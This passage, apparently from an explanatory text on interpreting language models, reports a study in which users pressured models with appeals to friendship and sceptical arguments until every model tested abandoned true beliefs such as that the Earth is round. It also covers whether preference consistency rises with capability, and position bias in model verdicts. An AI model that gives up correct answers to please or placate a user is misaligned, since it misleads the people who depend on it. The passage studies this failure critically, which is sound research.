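An interpreter can ask the same question about beliefs. Ann will change her mind about whether her bus is on time if someone shows her the timetable, but she won't give up the belief that 2 + 2 = 4 because a stranger asks her to. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether language models hold any beliefs this firmly. The five beliefs they chose were that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

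Each conversation began with the user denying one of these beliefs. The model corrected the user, who then applied up to 20 kinds of pressure without offering any evidence about the belief itself, such as appealing to friendship and trust, arguing that a model only repeats its training text and so can't know anything, using the model's earlier concessions against it, or criticising its way of arguing. The researchers counted a model as giving way if it accepted the false claim or suspended judgement. They ran each conversation five times.

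All eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, abandoned their answers under pressure from the user, typically after three to eight turns. Appeals to friendship were enough. In February 2026 the researchers tested eight successors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some resisted such appeals, explained what was wrong with them, and kept their answer even when the user threatened to leave. These models also eventually gave it up, mostly in response to sceptical arguments about whether a model can know anything.

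The experiment can show that a failure is possible, but not that it is common, because a model counted as giving way if it did so in any of the five runs. If a model had a 1% chance of giving way at each turn, and the turns were independent, it would give way at least once in five conversations of 20 turns about 63% of the time. This isn't an estimate for any real model, since the turns were not independent and the researchers reduced the randomness of the replies as far as they could. The researchers also did not try the same conversations on people.

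Suspending judgement about whether the Earth is round is also very different from believing that it is flat. A philosophy student may admit in a seminar that she cannot prove she has hands, and then pick up her coffee. To tell whether a model has given up a belief or only lost an argument, the interpreter should check whether the model still uses the belief. Suppose a user talks Ann's chatbot out of its view that contract C pays £10 when it rains. Later in the same conversation, the interpreter could ask the chatbot how much Ann will receive after a wet day. If it says £10, it has kept the belief for practical purposes. Sokol and colleagues also suggest probing the network when it concedes, to see whether its internal state for the claim changes too.

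The paper's conclusion is limited to the five beliefs under these conditions. It still gives an interpreter a reason to prefer short conversations when measuring what a model believes, because after twenty turns of pressure, the answers may reflect the pressure more than the model's beliefs.

### Whether consistency rises with capability

Several of these experiments compare weaker models with stronger ones:

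| Measure of consistency | Models | Does it rise with capability? |
|---|---|---|
| How well utilities fit choices between outcomes (Mazeika and colleagues) | 23 models, to December 2024 | Yes |
| Coherence of choices between tasks (Wang and colleagues) | 20 models, study of August 2026 | Yes |
| Agreement between stated and revealed rankings (Mahajan and colleagues) | 16 models, study of January 2026 | In one version of the test out of three |
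| Resistance to pressure on beliefs (Sokol and colleagues) | October 2025 and February 2026 | Newer models held out longer, but all gave way |

An older experiment had results similar to those in the first two rows. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares models' choices in everyday dilemmas before and after the prompt names the values at stake. The larger Llama 3 and Qwen2 models generally changed their choices less.

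The evidence for the third row is weaker than it may appear, because it comes from only 16 models and only one of the three versions of the test gave a positive result. In that version, models could be neutral about abstract values but had to choose in the dilemmas, and the correlation between capability and agreement was 0.58. In the other two versions it was −0.2 and −0.04, neither distinguishable from zero.

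Newer models aren't always less affected by order either. Claude Haiku 4.5 came out more than a year after GPT-4o-mini, yet the order of the summaries affected its verdict in nearly three times as many cases. The survey of reward modelling reports that position matters most when the two options are close in quality. A more capable model may therefore seem consistent when one option is clearly better but still choose by position when the options are close.

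How well utilities fit a model's choices has also become less informative as models have improved. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the small Qwen3.5 9B scored 93.6% on held-out choices, almost the same as the average for all seven models, yet none of the seven worked harder for outcomes it preferred. The evidence therefore supports the narrow claim that more capable models answer more consistently when choosing between two described outcomes. It is much less clear whether they also act more consistently on those preferences, and an interpreter who wants to know that about Ann's chatbot will have to carry out the fifth step separately for each preference.
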